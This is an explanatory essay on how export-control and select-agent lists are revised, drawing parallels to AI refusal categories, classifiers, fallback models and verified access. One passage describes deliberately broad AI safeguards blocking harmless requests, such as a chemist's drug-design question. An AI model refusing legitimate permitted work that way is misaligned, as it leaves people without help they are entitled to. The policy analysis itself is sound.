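# How export-control and select-agent lists are revised, and what this implies for AI refusal policy

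## What control lists and AI refusal categories do

A control list is an official list of items that require government permission to export, possess or transfer. Many of the items are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. Carmakers and shipyards use lasers that also interest armies, and vaccine laboratories grow the same anthrax bacterium that an attacker would want. AI developers have taken on the related task of deciding which requests a model should decline, block or hand to a weaker model. Each such class of requests is a refusal category.

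The people who write control lists and AI refusal categories must specify what is dangerous before anyone asks for it, but what is dangerous changes. Every advanced army once needed horses, for example, but they have disappeared from most battles (Evans, 2014). States have long faced this problem. In the seventeenth century, the jurist Hugo Grotius divided goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war, and those useful in both war and peace. The Declaration of London of 1909 turned his scheme into three lists, but it let each state move goods to a stricter list on its own, and nearly all trade became contraband during the First World War. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) recounts this history as background to a study of how states amend their lists today.

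### The bodies that keep the lists

Four groups of states, usually called regimes, agree on common export-control lists. All four work by consensus, so a change passes only if no member objects. Each government then applies the agreed list through its own law.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies. Thirty-three states founded it in 1996 and 42 now belong, according to *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the communist bloc from 1950 to 1994. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes it as a voluntary association with no treaty and therefore no formal means of enforcement. Its Munitions List has 22 categories, and its Dual-Use List has ten, from advanced materials to aerospace.

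The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological items. Australia convened the first meeting in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and the group has grown from 15 countries to 42 plus the European Union (Wong, in *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*). It began with chemicals and added biological items in 1990. Its Common Control Lists are public, and many countries outside the group also use them, according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026).

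The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments began meeting in London the following year, and 48 now take part. The group's Trigger List covers material and equipment made especially for nuclear use, and its Dual-Use List covers industrial goods that could also help a weapons programme. The group gives its own account of this history in the International Atomic Energy Agency circular *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

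The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, along with the parts, materials and software used in them. The G7 countries set it up in 1987, and its handbook, MTCR (2017), lists 35 partners.

The other two lists are American. The Commerce Control List covers dual-use exports and is administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials add the regimes' entries to the American rules, as *Product Guidance*, an archived Commerce Department page from 2013, explains for missile technology. Governments may also add their own entries, but by common understanding they do not drop those a regime has agreed. Some entries in the bureau's regulations, such as the one for unprocessed western red cedar logs, have little to do with weapons.

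The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the possession and use of select agents inside the United States, as well as their transfer. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it has registered with the program. The list has 63, including the agents of anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease and the toxin ricin, according to the program's *About Us* page. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention oversees those that cause disease in people, and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service those that affect animals and plants. Some agents fall under both.

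### What a listing triggers

These lists generally do not ban the items on them. When an item appears on an export list, a company that wants to sell it abroad must apply for a licence, and a government decides whether to grant it. Evans expects governments to approve most applications. On this view, the system is valuable because it lets governments stop a particular sale when circumstances change.

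The Nuclear Suppliers Group puts the same idea more strongly, saying that "cooperation is the principle and restrictions are the exception" and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international safeguards. The IAEA circular contains no licensing figures to support this, and the group has a reason to stress its openness, since it acknowledges that non-members have accused it of depriving them of nuclear technology. The legal structure is at least consistent with the claim, because the group takes no collective decisions on licences and has no mechanism for limiting supply. The other three regimes also leave licensing decisions to national governments, so two members can read the same list entry and reach different decisions about the same buyer.

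Some entries come close to a ban. The missile regime divides its list into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, together with their major subsystems, and the guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" their transfer. Partners do not authorise any transfer of production facilities for Category I systems. They have more latitude over Category II, which includes many components with ordinary industrial uses, and judge each case on its facts. Governments can also treat an entry differently without changing its text. ExecutiveGov reports that the White House issued a memorandum instructing American agencies to review Category I exports more flexibly when the buyer is a partner with strong export controls.

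The select-agent list works through registration and vetting. Congress ordered the list in 1996, the year after police arrested a microbiologist who had misrepresented his reasons for buying three vials of plague bacteria. The case drew attention to how easily a person could obtain such organisms legally. A university laboratory that wants to study anthrax must register with the program, meet requirements on biosafety, security, training and reporting, and accept inspections, some unannounced. Each person who will handle the bacterium must first undergo an FBI security risk assessment. After that, the research can go ahead. In 2024 the program had 230 registered entities and carried out 196 inspections. It reports no confirmed theft from a registered entity since 2003, though that record doesn't cover anyone who never registered.

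### Entries and the objects they describe

An entry on a control list is a piece of text with certain parameters, which a physical item may or may not match. Evans argues that the entry and the item, which people tend to conflate, need separating because someone always has to determine whether the item matches the entry.

The European Union's dual-use list, for example, has an entry for imaging cameras containing a two-dimensional sensor array that is made from microbolometer material and responds to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. It has no general entry for infrared cameras. A company that wants to export a camera must work out, with the help of officials, whether its product fits that description. A licensing officer then compares the application with the entry, and a customs officer compares the camera with the licence at the border. Each of them can make a mistake, and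 the company and the licensing officer work largely from what other people have written about the camera.

The wording of control lists also causes problems. The regimes draft their lists in English, and the Russian translation of Wassenaar's entry on unmanned aerial vehicles also covered model aircraft, so the members agreed to add a note excluding them. An older entry on parachutes used the American term "rangers" and the British term "paratroopers" until a 2009 rewrite replaced both with "parachutists". Pictures do not remove the problem either. The MTCR handbook, which the US government produces to help officials recognise controlled goods, warns that an item in a photograph does not necessarily meet the specifications in the entry beside it.

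The officers' workload depends on how entries are drafted. A broad entry, such as vehicles "specially designed or modified for military use", lasts for years, but it brings in more applications and leaves more to judgment. With a detailed entry, exporters can see more easily whether a product is controlled, but the entry goes out of date sooner and, with enough technical detail, can start to resemble a blueprint for the object it controls.

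People have reason to want a list narrowed when it covers something they think is harmless, and widened when it omits something they think is dangerous. Their judgment about an unchanged object can also shift. In December 2025, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement removed entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems because they no longer saw any military significance in them, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

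### Three assumptions behind export controls

Evans divides an export-control system into lists, licensing and compliance, and identifies an assumption behind each. Lists depend on the items of concern being definable. Licensing depends on a government knowing whom to deny. Compliance, which covers customs checks, penalties and training for companies, depends on a government being able to control the transfer.

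A usable control-list definition has to meet several conflicting demands. Exporters and officials must be able to understand it, and it must exclude harmless objects without revealing how to build the controlled one. It must also stay valid for at least as long as the list takes to change, which is hardest for technology still being invented. A government could write an entry when someone has the idea, when a prototype exists or when production begins. Waiting makes the object easier to describe, but it also makes it more likely that a large commercial market has formed or that other states have learned to make it.

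To decide whom to deny, a licensing officer needs more than a list of hostile states and must establish that the end user named on the application is the real one. This is harder when the concern is a terrorist group than when it is a government. Nobody can undo an export, and a military capability may outlast the friendly relations that justified the sale. Export controls restrict foreign access, so they don't cover a citizen who misuses a controlled item at home, whereas the select-agent rules do because they apply to possession.

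The assumption that transfers can be controlled fails most plainly when an item is available everywhere. The Australia Group put *Clostridium tetani*, the bacterium that causes tetanus, on a list of biological agents because past biological warfare programmes had acquired it, while conceding in a footnote that the organism is ubiquitous. No licence can keep such an organism from spreading. Evans takes the purpose to be monitoring deliberate trade, and the entry makes sense on that reading, since an order for the bacterium may reveal something about the buyer. Evans was less hopeful about desktop 3D printers and gene synthesisers, because once the means of programming them were widespread, people could develop new applications in days or weeks, while a list takes months or years to change.

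Evans does not conclude that export controls are useless when one of the three assumptions weakens. The case for relying on a list depends on how well the assumptions describe the item, and states also have other tools, such as intelligence work, secrecy rules and better defences.

### The parts of a refusal category

A refusal category has a similar structure. The developer writes a policy describing a class of requests that it does not want a model to fulfil. That policy corresponds to the entry, and a particular request, however the user words it, corresponds to the object.

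A developer can train a model to recognise requests that fall in a refusal category and decline them. The developer can also use a classifier, a separate automated system that checks whether a request or an answer falls in the category. Either method has to interpret the category, as a licensing officer interprets an export list.

The last part is the action that follows a match. The model may refuse, or the system may block the answer. Some developers use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Some also offer verified access, which relaxes refusals for users they have vetted.

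Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* shows how these parts work in practice. Suppose a chemist asks Claude Fable 5.2 for help designing a drug molecule. Anthropic's safeguards cover drug design as a dual-use area of biology. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag any of this, the app displays a notice and Opus 5, a less capable model, answers in the same conversation. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are instead blocked, with no fallback model. A security professional whose defensive work is also blocked on the Opus model can apply to a verification programme.

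AI safeguards also produce mismatches. A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguards block, and a false negative is a harmful request that they let through. Anthropic describes its blocking safeguards as "intentionally broad" and says it is working to reduce false positives. For now, it does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. The chemist in the example may therefore have done nothing wrong, much like an exporter whose ordinary commercial camera fits the text of a control-list entry.

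Evans's three assumptions also apply to refusal categories. The developer assumes that it can describe dangerous requests well enough for a classifier or a trained model to recognise them. Where it offers verified access, it assumes that it can tell which users to trust. It also assumes that withholding an answer keeps a capability out of the wrong hands. When requests fall back to a weaker model, this last assumption holds only if that model lacks the capability the developer wants to withhold.

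## How the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group change their lists

A change to a Wassenaar list begins with a proposal from a member government. If all the members agree, the plenary adopts the change in December, and governments can take another year to write it into national law. Evans described this procedure in 2014. Later documents from the arrangement's secretariat and governments show much the same steps, but with more proposals to consider.

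### A Wassenaar proposal through the year

A government proposing a change fills in a form with thirteen sections. It gives its name, a title for the proposal, the current text of the entry, and the text it wants instead. The title is often the object's everyday name, which may not appear anywhere on the list. Under "background", the government gives a reason for the change that it thinks the other members will accept.

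The technical justification comes next, and for a new or wider control it usually rests on a security need. In 2007, for example, a proposal to change the text on fibre lasers argued that they were light, small and efficient enough to be built into a portable, battery-powered weapon that dazzles people. Such a weapon would be hazardous to the unaided eye at hundreds of metres or even kilometres. Four more sections cover the arrangement's selection criteria. The form ends with any consequential changes to other entries, a proposed date for reviewing the new text, and other information.

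The founding states approved Wassenaar's criteria for listing dual-use items in 1994, while they were still negotiating the arrangement, and members last amended them in 2005. Under the version in the arrangement's compendium of best practices (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018), an item belongs on the list if it is a "major or key" element in a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. Members should also consider how easily buyers can get the item from suppliers outside the control system (its foreign availability), whether governments can effectively control its export, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. They should normally not list an item that another regime already controls, unless Wassenaar's own purposes call for extra coverage.

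The criteria are not weighted, so members have to negotiate when they conflict. For example, an item may matter a great deal to armies but also be on sale in a dozen non-member countries. The criteria also leave out the burden on civilian users. Governments bring that into the discussion, because their experts consult industry before proposing a change, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates*, a presentation by the then head of the secretariat (Griffiths, 2020).

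A government that wants to narrow or remove an entry usually argues that the current text fails one of the criteria. Evans thinks members debating satellites probably heard this kind of argument, with evidence that non-members could supply objects with similar functions.

The Wassenaar Arrangement applies different tests to different parts of its lists. In 2020 its Dual-Use List had over 1,000 entries, of which members had also placed 170 on a Sensitive List and 80 on a Very Sensitive List. To qualify as sensitive, an item must be a key element of advanced conventional military capabilities, and its spread must threaten to significantly undermine the arrangement's aims. General commercial materials and components should stay off the Sensitive List. The only criterion for the Munitions List is that the item was specially designed or modified for military use.

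In Evans's account, the government uploads its proposal to a secure information system in early March. While the other members work out their positions, the secretariat compiles the history of that part of the list, including the reasons for earlier changes. The Experts Group, in which members' specialists negotiate the lists, then meets for two weeks in June. It agrees on some proposals quickly and sets up technical working groups for others. Members can offer counter-proposals. A poll at the end of the meeting shows each state's position.

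Over the summer, officials look for parameters and threshold values that every member can accept. The working groups write reports for the Experts Group's autumn meeting. If the experts agree there, the text goes to the plenary for ratification. Otherwise, members reject the proposal or reconsider it the following year.

The calendar has since shifted slightly. Expertise France's *Updating the control lists*, an undated training script from the French technical cooperation agency, says the experts meet in April, June and September, with the binding vote in September. A policy group then considers the result before the December plenary.

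The workload has grown more noticeably. Evans put it at roughly 60 proposals in an average year, often with six weeks of discussion. Griffiths counted 102 proposals in 2019, with about 288 papers in total, and reported that members agreed on about 52 per cent of them. Expertise France also puts the number at around 100 a year. The agreement rate is a poor measure of the proposals' quality, because a single objection can block one. Evans notes that several states have vetoed every change in a given year to make a wider political point.

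Evans also reports an "unspoken rule" that a proposal can stay under consideration for only three years, after which its sponsor must withdraw and reformulate it. The rule doesn't appear in Griffiths's presentation or in the French script, and since it was never written down, it is hard to tell whether members still follow it. Under the missile regime's stricter version, a proposal that failed to reach consensus after two years could not be reintroduced.

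Many of the changes that members adopt are small. Between 2016 and 2019, they reworded several Munitions List entries to replace phrases such as "adapted for war use", which they considered too subjective. They also deleted the performance criteria from an entry on diesel engines, so that it covered every diesel engine specially designed for submarines. Members added some new subjects as well, including sub-orbital vehicles in 2019.

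The 2025 round followed the same pattern. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also continued a systematic review of both lists, which suggests they don't rely only on individual proposals to find outdated entries. In late November 2026, the December 2025 lists were still current on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, which also gives the selection criteria, and the next plenary was due in December.

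### From the plenary to national law

Evans found that countries using the Wassenaar lists unchanged could put a new entry into force immediately, while others needed almost a year to translate the text or fit it into a differently organised list.

The European Union is among the slower to adopt changes to these lists. Its 2025 update brought in the Wassenaar lists of December 2024 and a missile-regime annex from March 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The update took effect on 15 November 2025, less than three weeks before the Wassenaar Arrangement published its next lists on 5 December, according to a newsletter from the University of Liège (2025).

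The following round took a similar time. The European Commission announced on 14 September 2026 that it had updated the EU list to match the regimes' 2025 decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). In October, Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade told companies to expect the 2025 changes in early December (*Notice to exporters 2026/24*, 2026). A later version of the notice, reposted by Mr. Sanctions (*Notice to Exporters 2026/24*, 2026), says the regulations were due to come into force on 1 December, almost exactly a year after the plenary.

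French controls on military goods take longer to change because the text passes through two European instruments first. In the first half of the year after the plenary, the EU updates its common military list, which doesn't yet bind member states. In the second half, the European Commission adopts a binding directive. France then amends its own decree in the first quarter of the following year. If a government filed a proposal in early 2026 and every step went to schedule, a French exporter would have to comply in early 2028.

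Because of this delay, the experts have to judge what a technology will look like when the control takes effect. Evans says this is manageable in some categories but causes many difficulties when a technology advances by generations within a few years, as computers did.

Governments can also add controls without waiting for every member to agree. The British and EU updates of 2026 both included controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, as well as the changes the regimes had agreed, while Russia was blocking additions at Wassenaar.

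### How the Australia Group decides

The Australia Group had a much less formal procedure when Evans studied it. It had no standard form and no technical working groups like Wassenaar's, and it handled between zero and a dozen proposals a year. The Australian government circulated proposals, and members first considered them at a meeting held between the annual plenaries. Experts met during plenary week to discuss general advances in chemistry and biology, and the group could set up a temporary advisory body on a particular subject, as it did for synthetic biology. Company representatives sometimes attended the expert meetings as part of a national delegation.

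A good deal of the work took place between pairs of governments. In an example Evans gives, one state wants to propose a control on micro-reactors (very small chemical reactors) and first discusses it with another state. The two governments find that they need to consider more than the reactors' technical characteristics, including how many the market can supply, how the chemical industry uses them and how the technology is developing.

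The group has since become more institutional. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes a permanent meeting of technical experts on new and evolving technologies. Licensing and policy officials gather separately in an Implementation Meeting, which decides on proposals by consensus. Its decisions on the lists usually don't need the plenary's approval. The group also publishes the factors its members consider when they add an item, so outsiders have some idea of what may be added next.

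Members can also change a list without meeting, through a silence procedure. The chair circulates the proposed change with a deadline, and if nobody objects in time, the group treats it as agreed. Brockmann says the group has occasionally used this procedure for its control lists.

In 2009, the Australia Group removed "white pox", a smallpox-like virus, from its list of biological agents. Members discussed the removal in person and recommended it at their September plenary, then adopted it in October through a silence procedure. This saved them from waiting for another meeting but still required consensus, because any member could have stopped the change by objecting. The American rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Both the Understandings Reached at the 2009 Australia Group (AG)* (2010), took effect on 23 March 2010, about five months after the members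 adopted the change.

Russia belongs to the other three regimes but not to the Australia Group. Brockmann judges that the group has agreed on list changes more consistently than the other three, though some analysts had expected more from such like-minded members. Critics attribute this shortfall to the need for consensus, a lack of high-level political support and the group's schedule of at most two meetings a year.

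Brockmann adds that some of the delay is deliberate. The characteristics that might define an emerging technology are often still changing, and governments may not want to give up research or sales before they have agreed on how dangerous the technology is. Many prefer to warn companies and laboratories and rely for now on catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items when the buyer or intended use raises concern.

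The Australia Group changed its lists in both 2025 and 2026, but its public statements give much less detail than those of Wassenaar, which publishes a summary of changes with its lists. The EU and British updates of 2026 include the Australia Group's 2025 decisions. In June 2026, the group's chair reported further updates "in response to the changing threat landscape" but did not name any entries. Exporters can still find the changes by comparing the new lists with the old ones.

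### The link to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, has three lists of chemicals called schedules. Evans found that the Australia Group generally waits for the treaty's members to amend these schedules and then adjusts its own chemical lists to match. If a change is urgent and the treaty's members cannot agree, the group will probably seek agreement among its own members.

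The Australia Group's chemical list does not exactly match the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention because the two have different purposes. The treaty's members use the schedules to check that none of them is making chemical weapons, so the schedules include both weapons agents and precursors, the chemicals used to make them. The Australia Group uses its list for export licensing and includes precursors but not agents. Some of these precursors are produced too widely for treaty inspectors to monitor usefully.

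Evans, citing a count by the researcher Alexander Kelle, reports that 24 of the group's 63 precursors were on none of the schedules. Critics have argued that controlling these chemicals goes against a treaty provision protecting peaceful trade. The group lists them because someone is known or suspected to have sought them for weapons. This keeps the list short compared with the some 75 million substances known to chemists when Evans was writing, but it also makes the list unlikely to include a chemical that nobody has yet tried to misuse.

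The schedules stayed the same from 1997, when the treaty took effect, until 2019. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, a nerve agent from a group developed in the Soviet Union. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, died that July after exposure to the same poison. The treaty already prohibited the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including agents the schedules did not name, but its stricter declaration and inspection rules for listed chemicals did not cover the Novichoks.

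In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1, which has the tightest rules. Russia then made its own proposal. The proposals went to the treaty's Executive Council and then to the annual conference of all members, which adopted both sets of additions on 27 November 2019, more than 20 months after the attack. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Most of the time between adoption and taking effect was a 180-day waiting period that the treaty requires.

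### A full review by the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The procedures described so far depend on someone noticing a problem with a particular entry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group instead reviewed both of its lists in full between 2010 and 2013. Its Trigger List had barely changed since the 1970s, nor its Dual-Use List since the 1990s. Governments had made amendments one at a time, without assessing the lists systematically. In 2009, members of a technical working group on isotopes and enrichment pointed out that some of the control parameters were no longer relevant, and the 2010 plenary agreed to a review.

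According to Evans, governments submitted about 120 proposals and approved 54. Most proposals were to modify entries, some were to add them, and only a few were to delete them. The technical group held nine official sessions of about a week each, and members also met informally and exchanged drafts on a secure website.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no standard proposal form before 2010, so it created one. Besides the old and new text, governments had to describe the item's non-nuclear uses and how the change would affect non-nuclear trade. Wassenaar's form has no section for this. The group also expected outside scientific evidence for a proposal's claims. Some governments pointed to new technology or to loopholes that enforcement officers had found, and others cited intelligence that a country was seeking equipment not yet on the list.

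The review removed few controls because members wanted the lists to stay "non-proliferation proof" and thought that licensing officers could consider economic interests later. They agreed to decontrol an item only when listing it burdened industry in some way other than restricting sales. Evans reports that commercial concerns never prevented members from settling a proposal. That may be partly because items were so hard to remove. A full review can find entries that nobody has had a reason to challenge, but it will not shorten the lists much if members start out preferring to keep them.

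Several participants told Evans that the review would become a continuing process, though the group's 2013 public statement did not mention this. The group has still continued to make changes. The EU's 2025 update drew on a July 2024 version of the group's dual-use guidelines, and its 2026 update included further decisions from 2025.

### Who can start a change

Only governments can submit a proposal to a regime, but the idea often comes from someone else. A defence ministry may notice that a new technology falls outside the current definitions, or an intelligence agency may learn what a foreign weapons programme is trying to buy. Licensing officers see which entries confuse companies. Companies complain when they need a licence for a product that foreign competitors can sell freely, and many proposals to remove an entry begin this way. Occasionally a company designing a new military product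 suggests adding it to the list. The most common proposals modify an existing entry, and they can come from any of these sources or from non-governmental organisations.

Access to the revision process varies by country and industry. The US Commerce Department holds regular technical advisory meetings at which companies, academics and non-governmental organisations can suggest changes. Trade bodies such as the Aerospace Industries Association have helped build links between companies and national delegations. For a part of the list that seldom changes, the process may start with an email or phone call to the responsible office. A company without such contacts can still write to its government, but the government decides whether to pursue the idea.

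Officials also consider a proposal's prospects before they submit it. They look at whether a similar one has failed and how the new wording would affect industries in other member states, since those governments will consult their own companies. A proposal may pass more easily in a year with many others, or fail because one member is blocking everything that year.

Companies, researchers and non-member states have no vote on list changes, even when the changes affect them. Companies and researchers depend on a government to represent them, and the Australia Group keeps its deliberations confidential. Wassenaar's secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 non-member partner countries, according to Molnár, but their role is to be informed about the work.

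The Australia Group also allows a non-member to declare that it will follow the group's guidelines and lists. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025. The group has offered Kazakhstan help with applying the controls, including briefings on list changes. A country that makes this declaration has no part in the group's decisions unless it becomes a member, which requires the consent of every existing member.

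## How the United States reviews its select-agent list

Export-control regimes revisit their lists when their members decide to, but Congress requires American officials to review the select-agent list at least every two years. The officials must also publish most changes in draft and respond to objections. The reviews have still run well past two years, and removing three species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause the livestock disease brucellosis, took nine years.

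### The two-year duty

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires the health secretary to list the agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety, and the agriculture secretary to list those that threaten animals, plants or the products made from them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) do this work for the secretaries and run the program. Officials call an agent on both lists an overlap agent. If only one department removes an overlap agent, laboratories must still register it with the other.

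CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the final rule that removed *Brucella*, gives the criteria for the health list. The health secretary must consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is and how it reaches people, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. The secretary may also consider other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people. CDC's reviewers divide these into narrower factors, such as the fatality rate, long-term illness, existing immunity and the burden on hospitals.

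The agriculture secretary applies similar criteria to animals and plants, and also considers an agent's effect on the sale of farm products. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), the companion to CDC's rule, describes another criterion that Congress added in 2018. The secretary must now consider whether listing an agent would seriously hold back research into the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. The health secretary has no such explicit instruction, so the two departments can judge the same overlap agent by different tests. Neither set of criteria has weights or a passing score.

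CDC takes advice from a committee made up entirely of federal employees. Its members come from CDC, the National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and several agriculture and biodefence offices, according to an earlier CDC proposal, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2016). CDC also uses Homeland Security's assessments of which agents are a material threat. APHIS convenes separate groups of officials for plant and animal diseases.

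People outside government take part through notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual way American agencies make regulations. The departments may first publish an advance notice asking what should change. They then publish a proposed rule with the exact changes and their reasons, and take comments, typically for 60 days. They publish the final rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and respond there to the arguments people raised. The 2024 changes took effect 30 days after publication. Unlike at Wassenaar, a laboratory that wants an agent removed can therefore make its case directly, without a government sponsor, and no single objector can block the change.

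The departments have treated the two-year schedule loosely. APHIS's final rule (2017) completed what the agency counted as its fourth biennial review, in the fifteenth year after the Act. The next review ended in December 2024, though APHIS wrote that it had begun that review within two years of completing the previous one. The agency seems to read the deadline as a date for starting a review, although the Act also requires the secretary to republish the list every two years.

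### Tier 1, a stricter class within the list

For the first decade, the list put all agents in a single grade. In 2010 President Obama directed the departments, in Executive Order 13546, to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. The departments created this class, called Tier 1, in rules published in October 2012. APHIS's rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012), put most changes into force that December but gave laboratories until April 2013 to meet the revised requirements for security and biosafety plans.

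A laboratory holding a Tier 1 agent must have stronger security than other registered laboratories, enrol its staff in an occupational health programme and carry out site-specific risk assessments. Officials can respond to new evidence about a listed agent by moving it into or out of Tier 1.

In the 2024 review, CDC moved one agent, Nipah virus, up to Tier 1 because it spreads between people, kills an estimated 40 to 100 per cent of those it infects and often leaves survivors with neurological damage. Nine of the ten commenters on this change opposed it. Most of them said CDC hadn't justified treating Nipah more strictly than other listed agents in the same laboratory risk group. CDC disagreed and went ahead. The change cost laboratories very little, since all eight registered for Nipah already held other Tier 1 agents and met the extra requirements.

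Upgrading Nipah exposed a weakness in having two departments keep overlapping lists. Nipah is an overlap agent, but APHIS forgot to include the upgrade in its proposal. It added the upgrade in its final rule so that the two sets of regulations would match.

CDC also proposed moving the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1, the stricter class, while leaving the toxin in, because the bacteria themselves don't normally cause disease. Nine of 14 commenters agreed. Three objected that laboratories would struggle to follow one set of rules for the bacteria and a stricter set for the toxin, often within the same experiment. CDC accepted that the bacteria don't meet the executive order's standard for Tier 1, but kept them there because split rules would confuse laboratories and make inspections harder.

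### Nine years to remove *Brucella*

CDC first raised the removal of *Brucella abortus*, *B. melitensis* and *B. suis* in its February 2015 advance notice, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*. Sixteen commenters discussed the three species, and 14 favoured removal. The other two argued that "antibiotic treatment should not be considered for removing the agent". Their argument is hard to reconcile with the Act, which makes the availability of treatment one of the criteria.

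The two departments published different proposals on 19 January 2016. CDC wanted to remove all three species because antibiotics work against them, few patients die and people almost never infect one another. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2016) would have removed only *B. abortus* and *B. suis*. Farmers and officials had eliminated these two from domestic livestock, though wildlife and feral pigs still carried them, and government programmes were in place to control them. APHIS wanted to keep *B. melitensis* because it was an animal pathogen not found in the United States. That species would have become a "USDA-only" agent, as the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) pointed out in its comments, and laboratories working on it would have stayed under the select-agent rules.

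Both departments abandoned the removals exactly a year later, although 18 of the 24 comments on APHIS's proposal had been supportive and CDC's own advisers had recommended removing all three species. Officials wrote in CDC's final rule in the Federal Register (2017), and in APHIS's, that they had considered the views of experts and federal advisory groups and had decided not to finalise the list changes "at this time". They identified no new fact or objection that had changed their minds.

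The same rules tightened the requirements for confirming that samples contain no live agent. This was a response to the Defense Department's discovery in 2015 that it had inadvertently sent out anthrax samples that might still be live. Officials may have been reluctant to shorten the list so soon afterwards, but neither department gave that as a reason.

The departments tried again in March 2020. CDC received 335 comments on its new advance notice. Of these, 325 supported removing at least one *Brucella* species and two supported keeping them. Its advisory committee met seven times between June and December 2020 to consider the comments. CDC and APHIS published their proposals on 30 January 2024, more than three years after the committee's last meeting. This time both proposals covered all three species.

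Researchers and animal-health groups told the departments that the rules were holding back work on wildlife vaccines and discouraging people from entering the field. State veterinarians and livestock associations wanted better diagnostic tests, because existing ones can give false positives that threaten a rancher's business. Public-health associations stressed that few patients die and that treatment is well established. CDC received 37 comments in favour of removal and none against.

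APHIS received 44 comments supporting the removal of all three species, 11 supporting the removal of *B. abortus* alone, and two opposing removal. One opponent wanted to wait for a better vaccine and said that more than 300 veterinary workers were exposed in an incident abroad while vaccinating cattle, and that several died. APHIS replied that doctors in the United States can treat such infections with widely available antibiotics and that deaths are rare. APHIS also responded to the other opponent, who claimed that *B. abortus* was not a real disease and served as a pretext for killing bison.

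The comments were lopsided partly because scientists and ranchers deal with the burdens of a listing every day, while the risk of misuse is spread across a public that rarely reads the Federal Register. CDC acknowledged that removing *Brucella* from the list could make theft or interest in it as a weapon more likely, and that nobody could measure the effect in advance, but it expected the increase to be minimal. Other safeguards stayed in place. The recommended biosafety level for laboratory work did not change, veterinarians must still report brucellosis in livestock, and APHIS requires a permit to move the bacteria.

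The departments published their final rules on 17 December 2024. The removals took effect on 16 January 2025, as the Federal Select Agent Program reminded laboratories that day in *2025 SA Grams* (2025). The removals came almost nine years after the first proposals and almost ten years after CDC's first notice.

Public comment took up little of that time, since the departments accepted comments for about two months in 2016 and again in 2024. More than six of the nine years fell in two gaps with no formal public steps, one from the 2017 decision to the 2020 notice and the other from the advisory committee's last meeting to the 2024 proposal.

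New medical evidence doesn't explain the delay either, since CDC gave much the same reasons in 2024 as in 2016. Its assessment of the risk of misuse relied on a 2006 review article that already described *Brucella*'s place among bioterrorism agents as "mainly of historical significance". The Department of Agriculture's position changed more. By 2024 APHIS had concluded that modern farming limits the spread of *B. melitensis* between farms, and Congress had told the department to consider the harm to research.

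The departments' 2024 proposals combined changes to the list with new biosafety and administrative requirements, many of which drew legal and practical objections. The departments finalised the list changes first so that the other requirements would not delay them. In 2017, by contrast, they had adopted the laboratory requirements and left the list unchanged.

Some of the other removals proposed in 2016 never happened. CDC had concluded that the bacteria that cause Q fever and epidemic typhus did not meet the Act's test for listing, which is whether an agent poses a severe threat to public health. In 2020 it again asked about removing them, but it did not propose this in 2024 and still lists both.

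### What the 2024 review left unchanged

CDC went against the majority of public comments on both of its Tier 1 proposals, once to tighten the rules for an agent and once to avoid loosening them.

| CDC's proposal in January 2024 | Comments for | Comments against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove three *Brucella* species | 37 | 0 | Adopted |
| Leave four hantaviruses off the list | 9 | 0 | Adopted |
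| Double the amount of conotoxin, a cone-snail poison, that is exempt from the rules | 8 | 0 | Adopted |
| Take botulinum-producing bacteria out of Tier 1 | 9 | 3 | Dropped |
| Put Nipah virus in Tier 1 | 1 | 9 | Adopted |

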